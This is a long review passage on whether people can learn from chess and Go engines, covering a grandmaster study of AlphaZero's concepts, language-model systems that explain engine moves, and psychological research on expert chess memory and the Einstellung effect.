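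To learn more about the first concept, the researchers compared its vector with those of known human concepts and found links to White's space and to recapturing material. They interpret this to mean that the plan tends to gain space, which is easier when White has little to begin with, and to win back material later. Both links fit the two puzzles, but they would also fit many other plans that begin with a sacrifice.

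*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person can predict if a superhuman chess concept is present in new positions. This would show whether a description, or a grandmaster, has captured the concept. Anyone with AlphaZero can check the answers by calculating v·z along the lines in any position. For example, a player could look at eight new puzzles and pick out the four that contain the concept. Players who found the right moves but couldn't sort the puzzles would have learned something other than the concept, or learned it in a form they couldn't recognise.

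### Chance and puzzle difficulty

Four players are too few to show how grandmasters in general would do, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. But they describe the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error is too small for the scores they report. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, showed no change on 3 and got worse on 2. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles and add up to 11, as they must to match the table, the standard error is at least 0.32.

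With an error of 0.32, chance alone would produce an average change this large about one time in fifty. A cruder calculation uses only the direction of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten concepts would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about one time in nine. So the improvement is probably more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the published error.

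Differences in difficulty between puzzles add a lot of noise to the scores. Suppose a player can solve exactly four of a concept's eight puzzles from the start and learns nothing. If the researchers split the eight at random into two sets of four, the player will score higher on the second set 24 per cent of the time, and lower equally often. A result like 0 of 4 followed by 2 of 4 therefore means little on its own. But because the split was random, the second set was as likely to be harder as easier, so difficulty can't easily explain why all four players improved. Something that raises scores would explain it better, and learning the concepts is only one possibility.

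### Practice, priming and AlphaZero's taste

By the third phase, the players had practised on puzzles of this unusual kind and seen a dozen or more solutions. They could have learned that the first move to come to mind was often wrong. This would have helped, because the puzzles came from positions in which even a very strong version of AlphaZero's network had preferred a move other than the solution.

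Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have been primed to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They argue that priming should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but top players also choose how long to look. Examining a queen sacrifice in every position would waste time in a normal game, but it was worth the effort in these puzzles, and the players knew this better in the third phase than in the first.

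A related problem with the scoring is that a player could score better by learning AlphaZero's preferences, such as giving less weight to material than people do and switching more readily between the two sides of the board. Schut and colleagues mention both tendencies when they compare its play with human play. Learning to find AlphaZero's move is an improvement if that move is clearly best, however the player describes the lesson, but if another move is nearly as good, a higher score may only reflect imitation. One could check this by having Stockfish calculate how much worse each player's moves were than the best move, before and after the lesson. Outsiders can't do so because the researchers withheld the individual answers for privacy.

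Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero's chess, including the study that probed its network for human concepts, so at least one player knew its style well before the first phase. This would tend to reduce his gain, but the scores are anonymous, so we can't tell whether it did.

A control could have shown whether the grandmasters' scores rose because they learned particular concepts or for other reasons, such as practice. The researchers used one for the student networks, which trained either on a concept's prototypes or on random positions, but every grandmaster studied only the concepts on which they were later tested. A player could instead have studied solutions for two of four concepts and then been tested on new puzzles from all four. Practice, priming and a general feel for AlphaZero's style of play should raise scores on all four, whereas learning particular concepts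 should raise them mainly on the two studied.

The test should also have included positions where the unusual move is wrong, like the near misses that Press and Golubev use to test their motifs. AlphaZero's idea worked in every puzzle in the grandmaster study. A player who had learned to play a bishop to g5 whenever it might provoke a pawn move would do well on the puzzles but badly in real games.

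### Missing knowledge or missed calculation

Even a well-controlled gain would not show what the players had lacked. The Lichess post suggests that they often knew the idea but missed a critical move in the variations, or found it hard to weigh one idea against another. For example, provoking a pawn move before retreating a bishop is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues agree, but it works here because of the queen sacrifice four moves later. A player who doesn't see that sacrifice has little reason to prefer g5 to e3.

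Schut and colleagues would answer that the new knowledge lies in the combination. People reject the sacrifice because it breaks their principles about material, while AlphaZero has no such habit. The grandmaster's failure to find the line fits both accounts, so the original puzzle can't distinguish between them. One could show grandmasters the position after the queen is gone, once with the pawn on h6 and once on h7, and ask who is better. Those who judge both correctly had the knowledge but missed the line, while those who think White is lost in both lacked the judgement that AlphaZero's evaluation supplied.

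The first-phase results are more consistent with missed calculation than one might expect if AlphaZero's concepts were superhuman. Before seeing any solutions, the players found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, and one of them found it in six of sixteen.

### Follow-up work

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grandmaster study, with or without a control group. Lomasov and colleagues came closest to reusing the method. They adapted the sparse vectors to a different chess network that plays without search, and used them to detect human concepts that experts had labelled. This corresponds to the static check in the original study, but doesn't include discovering new concepts or teaching them.

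They fitted such vectors on ordinary chess positions and then tested them on Chess960, a version that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts and from 85.7 to 74.6 per cent for pawn play in the centre. Both concepts mean the same thing in the two versions, so a vector that seems to represent a concept may partly represent the kinds of position in which it usually occurs. The same could be true of AlphaZero's concepts, which Schut and colleagues found and tested only in standard chess. Part of the drop may have another cause, since vectors fitted and tested on Chess960 alone did no better on knight outposts than those fitted on ordinary chess, and only slightly better on central pawns.

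Schut and colleagues call for a larger study. They would also like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that a player who preferred the bishop on e3 could find out what was wrong with that choice. They note that their method finds only sparse, linear concepts and explains each plan with a single concept, although a plan may well involve several.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment outside chess that compared groups with an AI among their demonstrators to groups of people only. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. Participants learned a task from demonstrators in earlier generations and wrote down their strategies before and after learning from them, so the researchers could check whether people could state the counterintuitive strategy as well as carry it out.

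A similar experiment in chess would be fairly easy to run. AlphaZero's code and games are private, but Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters. One group of strong players could study the solutions to those puzzles while another studied equally surprising engine moves from unrelated positions. Both groups would then take the same test.

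## Programs that explain engine moves in words

Schut and colleagues had to describe AlphaZero's concepts themselves, because their method produced only vectors and positions. Other programs also write the explanation. Programs can now easily write fluent prose about chess, but it is harder to check whether that prose is correct.

### From tags to concepts

DecodeChess is a commercial program that comments on Stockfish's recommendations. According to DecodeChess' *Answering Frequently Asked Questions*, the program explains moves in terms of threats, plans, concepts and what each piece does. Chessify, a website that used to sell it as an add-on, advertised it as answering the question of why. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can judge only its output. The company warns that the program's explanations and evaluation graph may recommend different moves, because the engine searches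 to different depths for each.

Lee, Wu and colleagues trained a small language model, a program that learns from text how to write more of it, on 373,919 comments from an online chess forum (*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, 2022). They tagged the comments with details such as the commenter's verdict on the move and any alternative the commenter suggested. When the model comments on a new game, the chess engine Leela supplies these tags, so the model can recommend moves that the forum's members would not have found.

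Crowdworkers who could solve simple checkmate puzzles preferred these comments to those of a 2018 program at least 72 per cent of the time. But another comparison casts doubt on their judgement. Shown descriptions of moves from the full system and from a version that received no information about the game, they preferred the full system's in only 55 of 100 cases, a margin that could easily be chance. Some also rejected comments that agreed with Leela. Lee and colleagues suggest that human judgement may not be enough to evaluate systems that play better than people.

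Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, gave a language model chess concepts to help it explain moves. They used linear probes to detect concepts such as king safety in Leela's network, and measured which ones a move changed most. They passed these concepts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with an engine evaluation. Five amateur players rated the comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments scored 0.36 for correctness without any help, 0.43 with the evaluation, and 0.60 with both the evaluation and the concepts. Comments by forum members scored 0.62.

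Most of this improvement came from fewer elementary mistakes. The rate of errors about illegal moves or non-existent pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.20. The rate of errors about long-term advantages stayed at 0.28 with the extra help, although concepts like king safety ought to help most with those errors.

### Checking one claim at a time

A rating for a whole comment can hide the mistakes in it. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split comments into single claims and had a language model check each one with chess software. One comment praised a queen move to e4 for centralising the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing an invasion along the e-file. The first claim was true, but the other two were false because the queen did not attack b4 from e4 and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

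They tested language models on 325 moves, with and without access to Stockfish and to tools that look up pieces, attacks and legal moves. For 125 of the moves, they also listed the main ideas in an expert's notes and counted how many each comment mentioned.

| Model | Wrong claims, no tools | Wrong claims, tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
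| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

The models also had trouble recognising bad moves. Stockfish's scores marked 41 of the 265 moves as mistakes or blunders. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five of them were among those 41. Criticising 39 moves at random would have caught about six. With tools, GPT-5.4 caught all 41 and wrongly criticised two others. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this mainly shows that a model can use the engine's evaluations, not that it judges chess better.

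A comment can avoid factual errors and still leave out the main reason a move is strong. In one position, Black gives check with the queen on h4, and White's king has to go to g1. Black's rook then captures a bishop on g2 with check, which opens a diagonal and wins White's queen. One comment correctly called the queen check the strongest move and gave a defensible description of Black's attack on the king, but it didn't mention the rook capture that decides the game.

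The published error rates are probably too low. GPT-5.4 did the checking, and four experienced players reviewed 50 of its verdicts. They agreed with 83 to 94 per cent of its rejections but only 14 to 57 per cent of its approvals. The second range understates their agreement, because the researchers counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect. Still, this method is much better than having a language model grade whole comments. Among comments in which at least half the claims were wrong, Kim and colleagues' automatic judge gave 39.8 per cent a relevance score of 4 or more out of 5.

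The error rates also leave out claims that the software cannot check, such as that a move gains the initiative. A strategic explanation can therefore pass this test even if its central claim was never checked.

### Playing from a written plan

Cui and colleagues test a description by having someone use it to play. To write the description, they build a small tree from the engine's best move at each of the player's turns and up to three replies by the opponent. A language model then turns the tree into a short plan. During the test, the opponent plays whichever of up to three replies the player handles worst.

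On 100 puzzles from Lichess, OpenAI's o3 model reached positions with an average winning chance of 62 per cent without help, 81 per cent with a written plan and 85 per cent with the raw tree. Stockfish reached 88 per cent. The plans therefore kept most of the tree's useful information in a form people can read.

To see whether people benefit too, the researchers gave 30 students puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. The students got the book's solution for some puzzles, a plan by o3 for others, and no help for the rest. The table shows the average winning chance they reached.

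| Help | Opponent plays the engine's first choice | Opponent plays the most awkward of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% |
| The book's solution | 57% | 53% |
| Plan by o3 | 60% | 51% |
| Stockfish plays instead | 72% | 72% |

Both kinds of text helped. The o3 plans helped slightly more when the opponent played the expected moves, and the book helped slightly more otherwise, but these gaps were small compared with the differences between students.

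One puzzle shows how this test differs from checking claims. White's queen captures a knight on d5. If Black's queen recaptures, a white knight goes to c7, attacking Black's king and queen at once, and White ends up a piece ahead. The book's one-sentence explanation and the o3 plan give the same moves, but the plan calls the knight on d5 a pawn. Hebbar and colleagues would count that as an error, but a student who follows the plan still plays the right moves.

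Each of these plans gives instructions for a single position. The study did not test whether students who followed the plans later played better in positions without one.

### Motifs written as programs

Press and Golubev, who test explanations on new positions, require each idea as a motif, in the form of a small program that takes a position and returns true or false, so nobody can argue about whether it applies. To explain why one move is better than another, they proceed as follows:

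1. Choose a position from a master game in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and the alternative loses it.
2. Have Stockfish continue the game in several ways after each move until the position is quiet. Keep 12 positions in which the advantage remains (positives) and 12 that follow the weaker move (negatives).
3. Go back to the good continuations and have the player make a weaker move later on. Keep eight of the resulting positions, called nearby negatives. They look much like the positives, but the advantage has gone.
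4. Show a language model four positives and four negatives, and get a motif that should be true of the positives only.
5. Run the motif on the other eight positives, the other eight negatives and the eight nearby negatives, and calculate its accuracy on each group. The lowest of the three accuracies is the motif generalization score.

The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" could produce these invented results:

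| Group | Correct answer | Motif returns true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | True | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Negatives | False | 1 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Nearby negatives | False | 6 of 8 | 25% |

The score is 25 per cent. Averaging the three accuracies would give 71 per cent and hide the failure on the nearby negatives.

When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for general chess ideas, they mostly got accidental features. Anthropic's Opus 5 proposed the motif that each side has a queen and at least one rook, which scored zero because it was true in every nearby negative. For another position, the same model proposed that White has a pawn on the fifth rank or beyond and Black has no bishop or knight in White's half. That motif scored 87.5 per cent, so it was wrong about at most one position in each group.

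### The discovery loop

To get better motifs, Press and Golubev built BinProp, which collects general motifs before explaining any particular move. A language model proposes a motif, and a computer runs it on 100,000 positions that Stockfish scores as clearly good for the player to move and 100,000 that it scores as clearly bad. The motif has to be true at least one percentage point more often in the good positions. "The player to move is ahead in material" passes with a gap of 56 points.

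The method also avoids keeping near-duplicates. If an existing motif is true in more than 70 per cent of the good positions where the new one is true, the method accepts the new motif only if it has a larger gap, and then removes the old one. The language model receives the result, often with positions where its motif failed, and proposes another. After 100 rounds, the eight language models had collected between 11 and 44 motifs each.

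To explain a move, BinProp tests every motif in its collection on the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is its accuracy on the positives or its accuracy on the negatives, whichever is lower. BinProp multiplies the fit by the motif's gap and picks the three motifs with the highest products. A motif with a gap of 0.16 and a fit of 1 would therefore rank above one with a gap of 0.56 and a fit of 0.25, since their products are 0.16 and 0.14.

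### Scores and what they mean

BinProp raised all eight models' average scores in chess. Anthropic's Fable 5 improved the most, from 3.1 per cent with direct questions to 29.6 per cent, which was also the highest score. The smallest gain, 4.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, could be due to chance.

A score of 29.6 per cent is hard to interpret because a program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent, or about three of eight right in its worst group. Real motifs can score lower because they tend to give the same answer for similar positions. A motif that is true of both the positives and the nearby negatives scores zero, even if the idea is sensible. The rise from 3.1 to 29.6 per cent means that total failures became much rarer, but even the best collection often fails to separate the positions a particular explanation is about.

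Another experiment gives better evidence that the motifs are predictive. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs, gave each motif a weight and used the weighted sum to judge which of two continuations was better. Sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66). Both measures depend on Stockfish's evaluations, so some correlation is expected, but the result suggests that the score measures something useful for choosing moves.

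It is less clear that the discovery loop helped. In shorter runs that used about the same amount of text, three of the four best models scored higher when they proposed motifs without feedback. Fable 5 scored 16.0 per cent this way and 10.5 per cent with the full loop. Checking the fit made a much larger difference. When the researchers ranked motifs by their gap alone, removing this check lowered Qwen3.5's score from 17.8 to 1.6 per cent. Choosing at random among the motifs that passed the check worked about as well as BinProp's ranking.

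Press and Golubev also had Fable 5 write explanations using the two earlier methods, and scored them. Kim and colleagues' method got 5.1 per cent, and Cui and colleagues' got at most 2.8 per cent. The comparison favours BinProp, because the other methods produce prose that a language model first had to convert into motifs, and because a plan for meeting three particular replies is unlikely to contain an idea that holds across 24 positions.

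### What titled players preferred

Fifteen titled players, none of them a grandmaster, compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so there may be no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

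Preferences were stronger where the players agreed more. On questions that all of them answered the same way, they chose BinProp 74.6 per cent of the time, but the uncertainty interval around that figure also includes 50 per cent. Selecting questions by agreement exaggerates any preference, because it removes those on which the players were closely divided.

The score also doesn't measure what the players judged, because BinProp scores the program and writes the prose afterwards. Many of the better motifs are lists of alternatives. One of Fable 5's is true if the player is not behind in material, has no piece at risk and meets at least one of several other conditions, such as being able to win material by a capture, besieging a weak pawn, having a safe advanced passed pawn or dominating the squares around the enemy king. The prose mentions only the alternative that applied, but BinProp scored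 the whole list, so a player who remembers only "besiege the weak pawn" has learned a rule that was not scored on its own.

### Go and other games

For Go, Press and Golubev used KataGo to score the positions and left the discovery settings unchanged. All eight models improved again, and Fable 5 scored highest, rising from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent. Direct questions had again produced accidental motifs, such as one that covered only a fixed three-by-three block of points. BinProp found motifs that a Go player would recognise. One estimates territory from the stones nearby, and another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties.

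Because KataGo's evaluations determine which positions count as good, a motif scores well by matching them even where they are wrong. If KataGo overrated a large ring of stones, a motif that correctly treated the ring as dead would score lower.

The researchers also applied their motifs to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared it with the three alternatives that KataGo ranks highest, continued each line for eight plies, and found three motifs that hold after AlphaGo's move but not after the others. These motifs give a player something definite to look for, but they don't show why AlphaGo chose the move, since the comparison didn't use AlphaGo's own search.

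In shogi all eight models improved, though most improved by less. In draughts seven improved, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5 to 24.1 per cent, so collecting general motifs first does not always help.

### Whether a predictive motif is also faithful

Press and Golubev acknowledge that their score does not measure faithfulness, and no improvement in the score could change this. Suppose two engines give every position the same evaluation, but one computes it with a neural network and the other looks it up in an enormous table. The method would produce the same positives, negatives and scores for both, although the table contains no chess ideas. Checking claims and playing from a plan have the same limitation, since these tests also use only the engine's moves and evaluations.

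Kim and colleagues' method comes closest of these to the engine's calculation, because its concepts come from Leela's activations. But a probe's reading can change after a move even if what it measures did not influence the choice of that move.

Motifs written as programs would make it easier to test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the position. A computer could search for small changes that make a true motif false, and for control changes that leave it true. None of these studies ran such a test.

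## How expert memory limits what can be learned from engines

A correct explanation of an engine's move is useful only if the player remembers it in the right position and can find the moves that follow. Psychologists have studied both skills in strong chess players since the 1940s. Their memory experiments did not involve learning from engines, so applying the results to engine advice is an inference.

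### What players recall after a few seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players chose a move. Masters thought of good moves early, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. He found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. He also showed players a position for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly.

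Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking at a middlegame position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. They also tested positions with the pieces scattered at random. All three players did worse on these than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master did no better than the others. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar arrangements of pieces, not from a better general memory.

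The master did worse than de Groot's players and complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange. On nine quieter positions from master games, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent. Positions that arise from an engine's unusual moves may be harder to remember for the same reason.

Later experiments showed that skill does help a little with random positions. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon tested 20 players with viewing times from one second to a minute. The table shows the share of pieces placed correctly after one second, estimated from curves fitted to the results.

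| Average rating of group | Real positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 25% | 9% |
| 2121 | 34% | 15% |
| 2498 | 71% | 19% |

Sala and Gobet combined studies from several fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and memory for random material (*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, 2016). Random material sometimes contains small familiar groups by chance, and experts know more of these groups.

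### Chunks and templates

Psychologists call such a group a chunk. A king on g2 with a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g3 and h4 could be one chunk, which a player stores and recognises as a unit. Chase and Simon timed players as they placed pieces on the board, and counted two pieces placed less than two seconds apart as part of the same chunk. In their theory, everyone can hold only a few chunks in short-term memory, but a master's chunks contain more pieces.

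Earlier experiments with physical boards underestimated how large chunks can be, partly because a player can hold only about six pieces in one hand. Reaching for more caused a pause, which researchers mistook for the start of a new chunk. When players rebuilt positions on a computer instead, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces, as Gobet and Simon report in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998).

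To explain such large chunks, Gobet and Simon proposed in *Templates in chess memory* (1996) that frequently used chunks develop into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. One template has a core of 13 pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7. Its slots record, for example, where White's king and rook stand. A player who recognises the opening recalls the core at once and can fill each slot in about a quarter of a second.

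The computer program CHREST puts this theory into practice. To memorise a position, it does the following:

1. It looks at one square and takes in the pieces up to two squares away.
2. It compares these pieces with its stored chunks.
3. If it finds a match, it keeps a pointer to that chunk in a short-term memory with room for three, or uses the chunk to fill a slot in a template.
4. If there is enough time, it learns. Creating a new chunk takes eight seconds, and adding information to an existing one takes two.

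Gobet and Simon trained three versions of their model on positions from masters' games. The versions, with 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks, roughly matched the three groups of players. When they switched off the template slots in the largest version, its recall after ten seconds fell from 84 to 64.5 per cent. The human masters averaged 92 per cent. The slots clearly help the model, but this is only indirect evidence that people have them.

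CHREST creates a slot only after it has stored several variations of the same pattern, so it would not form a template from one striking engine game. Its templates mostly represent positions 10 to 15 moves into familiar openings. If people learn the same way, they should learn an engine's opening ideas more easily than its middlegame ideas. That fits the evidence from Go, where the gains have come mostly in the opening.

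### How long it takes to store the patterns

An early simulation suggested that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and people usually quote 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was too high, because a single chunk could represent the same group of pieces anywhere on the board. Later experiments showed that chunks include the location of the pieces, which supports the higher estimate. Gobet and Simon chose the number of chunks in CHREST, 300,000, to match how well masters recall positions, so it is not an independent count.

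At eight seconds per chunk, learning 50,000 chunks would take 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours. Learning 300,000 would take 667 hours, about four months of full-time work. But reaching professional level takes nearly a decade of training, so the calculation must leave out most of the work.

This estimate counts only the creation of each chunk. If a player later adds four more pieces to each one, at two seconds per piece, the totals double to 222 and 1,333 hours. These totals still exclude the time needed to relearn forgotten chunks, learn which moves suit which pattern, and develop templates, which take at least several minutes each. The eight-second figure comes from experiments on learning verbal material, though it fits the chess data fairly well.

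At this rate, a player could store an engine idea of 100 chunks in 13 minutes. Finding chunks that apply to many positions is harder. Storing each of the 30 million or so positions of queen against two bishops as a separate chunk would take about 23 years at eight hours a day.

### How a pattern suggests a move

In Chase and Simon's theory, a chunk can work like an if-then rule. For example, if the opponent has an isolated pawn, the pattern may suggest putting a knight in front of it. The player imagines that move and recognises patterns in the resulting position, which suggest further moves. Recognition narrows the search to a few moves, as the policy does in Leela.

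Experts' eye movements are consistent with this. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, players with an average rating of 2238 looked more often at the pieces relevant to the best move than players with an average of 1786. The difference appeared within the first five places they looked. Familiarity also matters among strong players. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* found that players performed about one standard deviation better in openings they specialised in than in ones they did not play. That is about 200 rating points, roughly the difference between a grandmaster and a master.

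The theory implies that a player is unlikely to consider an engine's move if no familiar pattern suggests it. The move will also be hard to remember, because the player has no chunk or template to attach it to. A player can still find an unfamiliar move by checking every capture, or memorise it as an isolated fact. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study found some of AlphaZero's moves unaided.

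Some chess knowledge may also be too abstract to depend on a particular arrangement of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang's argument that such knowledge accounts for part of experts' memory advantage. For example, experts can recognise a "bad bishop", one on the same colour square as several of its own side's pawns, in two positions that otherwise look quite different. If Lane and Chang are right, players may be able to learn an engine's idea from a verbal description even if the examples of it share no visual pattern.

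### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

Knowing a pattern can also stop a player from finding a better move. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed players a position with two forced checkmates and asked for the shortest win. One was the smothered mate, which every strong player knows and which took five moves. The other was less familiar and took only three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only that mate worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

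| Players | Found the short mate when both worked | Found it when only the short mate worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International masters | 3 of 6 | all |
| Masters | 2 of 11 | all |
| Candidate masters | 0 of 11 | all |
| Class A (1800–2000) | not in this group | 5 of 8 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | not in this group | 1 of 8 |
| Class C (1400–1600) | not in this group | 0 of 8 |

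The international masters did about as well when the familiar mate was available as Class A players did when it wasn't. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar mate reduced strong players' performance to that of players about 600 rating points weaker. The estimate is rough because it comes from one position and small groups, but a second experiment with four other problems gave a similar result. Another 12 strong players predicted that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, but none of the candidate masters did.

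The players who failed to find the shorter mate spent eight or nine seconds searching for it, about as long as those who found it. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded where players looked during such a search. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to squares involved in the one they had already found. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet add that the distraction persisted after they altered the position to remove the familiar mate. Players who had seen the original position took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the altered one, while similar players who had not seen it took 37.

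The Einstellung effect depends on how good the familiar move is. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three others, it was a blunder, and no expert chose it. The experts who found the best move in the first problem gradually looked away from the familiar move, while those who chose the familiar move kept looking at it.

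This suggests that players will find it especially hard to adopt an engine's move when their usual move is nearly as good. Their usual move does not lose, so nothing prompts them to look further. Seeing the engine's choice shows them a better move in that position, but their usual move may still come to mind first in the next one.

Learning the conditions for a plan can cause errors too. In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 specialists in one opening. In the first position, Black's best plan was to push a pawn to g5. In the second, White's bishop stood on e2 instead of d3, which made the push a mistake. All 12 solved both positions. In the third, the bishop was still on e2, but a white knight stood on b3 instead of d4, and the push was good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven did. Most had considered and rejected it. A player who learns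 an engine's plan and a single exception to it could similarly reject the plan in a position where it works.

### Recognition and calculation

The strongest players in these experiments were the least affected, so the results do not show that knowledge makes experts inflexible in general. In the second experiment, the strongest players often saw the best move immediately. When international masters and grandmasters missed it at first in three of the four problems, they found it later in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the strongest players' flexibility to their greater knowledge, which includes less common patterns as well as familiar ones.

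Holding argued that chess skill depends on searching and evaluating moves more than on recognising patterns. In 1982 he and Robert Reynolds showed random positions to players of different strengths for a few seconds. Stronger players did not remember the positions better, but they were better at finding a good move. Because the positions contained few familiar patterns, Holding thought recognition could not explain the advantage.

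Gobet and Simon reply that it still could, because players may recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while calculating. Testing their memory of the position they start from would miss this. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since researchers cannot easily observe what a player recognises in an imagined position. Gobet and Simon accept that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, though not more widely.

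In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found clearer evidence that skilled players search more deeply. They used a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row, which is simple enough to model how people choose their moves. According to their model, people looked further ahead as they became more skilled. Skilled players also remembered positions more accurately, which supports a role for both abilities. If the same is true of chess, a player could know the pattern behind an engine's move and still be unable to calculate whether it works.

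### How hard it is to follow an engine's line

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure how difficult an engine's principal variation is for people to follow. At each ply, he takes the gap Δ between Stockfish's scores for the best and second-best moves. The chance that a player picks the best one is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/Δ₀</sup>)

where Δ₀ represents the player's ability to tell the moves apart. Barthelemy sets it at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. He then multiplies the chances for eight plies and expresses the result in bits:

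S = −log₂(p₁ · p₂ · … · p₈)

Barthelemy calls S the entropy of the line. If four of the eight moves are obvious and the other four are even choices between two moves, S is 4 bits and the chance of finding the whole line is one in 16. He considers lines above 4 bits too demanding for most people. The next table shows the results for an invented line in which the best move is always 50 centipawns better than the alternative.

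| Player | Chance of the best move at each ply | Entropy of the line | Chance of finding all eight plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99% | 0.1 bits | 95% |
| Intermediate | 73% | 3.6 bits | 8% |
| Beginner | 62% | 5.5 bits | 2% |

Barthelemy applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game with the beginner setting, but was often below 4 bits with the expert setting. Neither side was ahead by a full pawn in about 64 per cent of the positions, and high entropy for experts was most common in these balanced positions. He concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people because they depend on moves that most players would not find.

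The conclusion is plausible, but the study tested no beginners or intermediate players. All the positions came from elite games, and Barthelemy represented skill only by changing Δ₀. His measure also treats a choice between two equally good moves as difficult, although the player loses nothing by choosing either. This probably exaggerates the difficulty of balanced positions, which often offer several good moves.

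The formula can also underestimate difficulty, because it rates a move as easy to find if it is much better than the alternative. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' problems, the familiar move won material, but a queen sacrifice forced checkmate. The sacrifice was so much better that, according to the formula, players would almost certainly find it, but only 5 of the 12 candidate masters did.

### Engines that allow for a weaker partner

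Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines that choose moves a weaker player can follow up effectively. They call such moves interpretable. Michie had made a similar demand of endgame programs.

They tested the engines in two team games. In one, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece, he often picks a weaker move that suits his partner better.

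The weak partner was an earlier version of the human-like engine Maia, set to the level of someone rated 1100 on Lichess. Hamade and colleagues tried three designs for the strong partner:

- Tree adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia's own network, so it searches the moves that Maia is likely to play.
- Expector uses models of the other players to estimate which choice gives its team the best chance of winning. In the coin-toss game, it looks two plies ahead and considers every combination of who might move.
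- Attuned is a version of Leela with further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

All three scored more than 50 per cent against teams with a small version of Leela as the strong partner, counting a draw as half a win. Expector did best in the coin-toss game, with 66.5 per cent, and Tree did best in hand and brain, with about 60 per cent. In ordinary chess against Leela, Expector scored 14 per cent and Tree scored 0.5 per cent. A second Maia did not work as the strong partner, so similarity to the weak partner was not enough.

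In the coin-toss games, Expector's own moves lowered its team's winning chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, which more than made up for Expector's slightly worse moves. Some of the difference may come from setting problems for the opposing Maia, which also helps Expector's team win.

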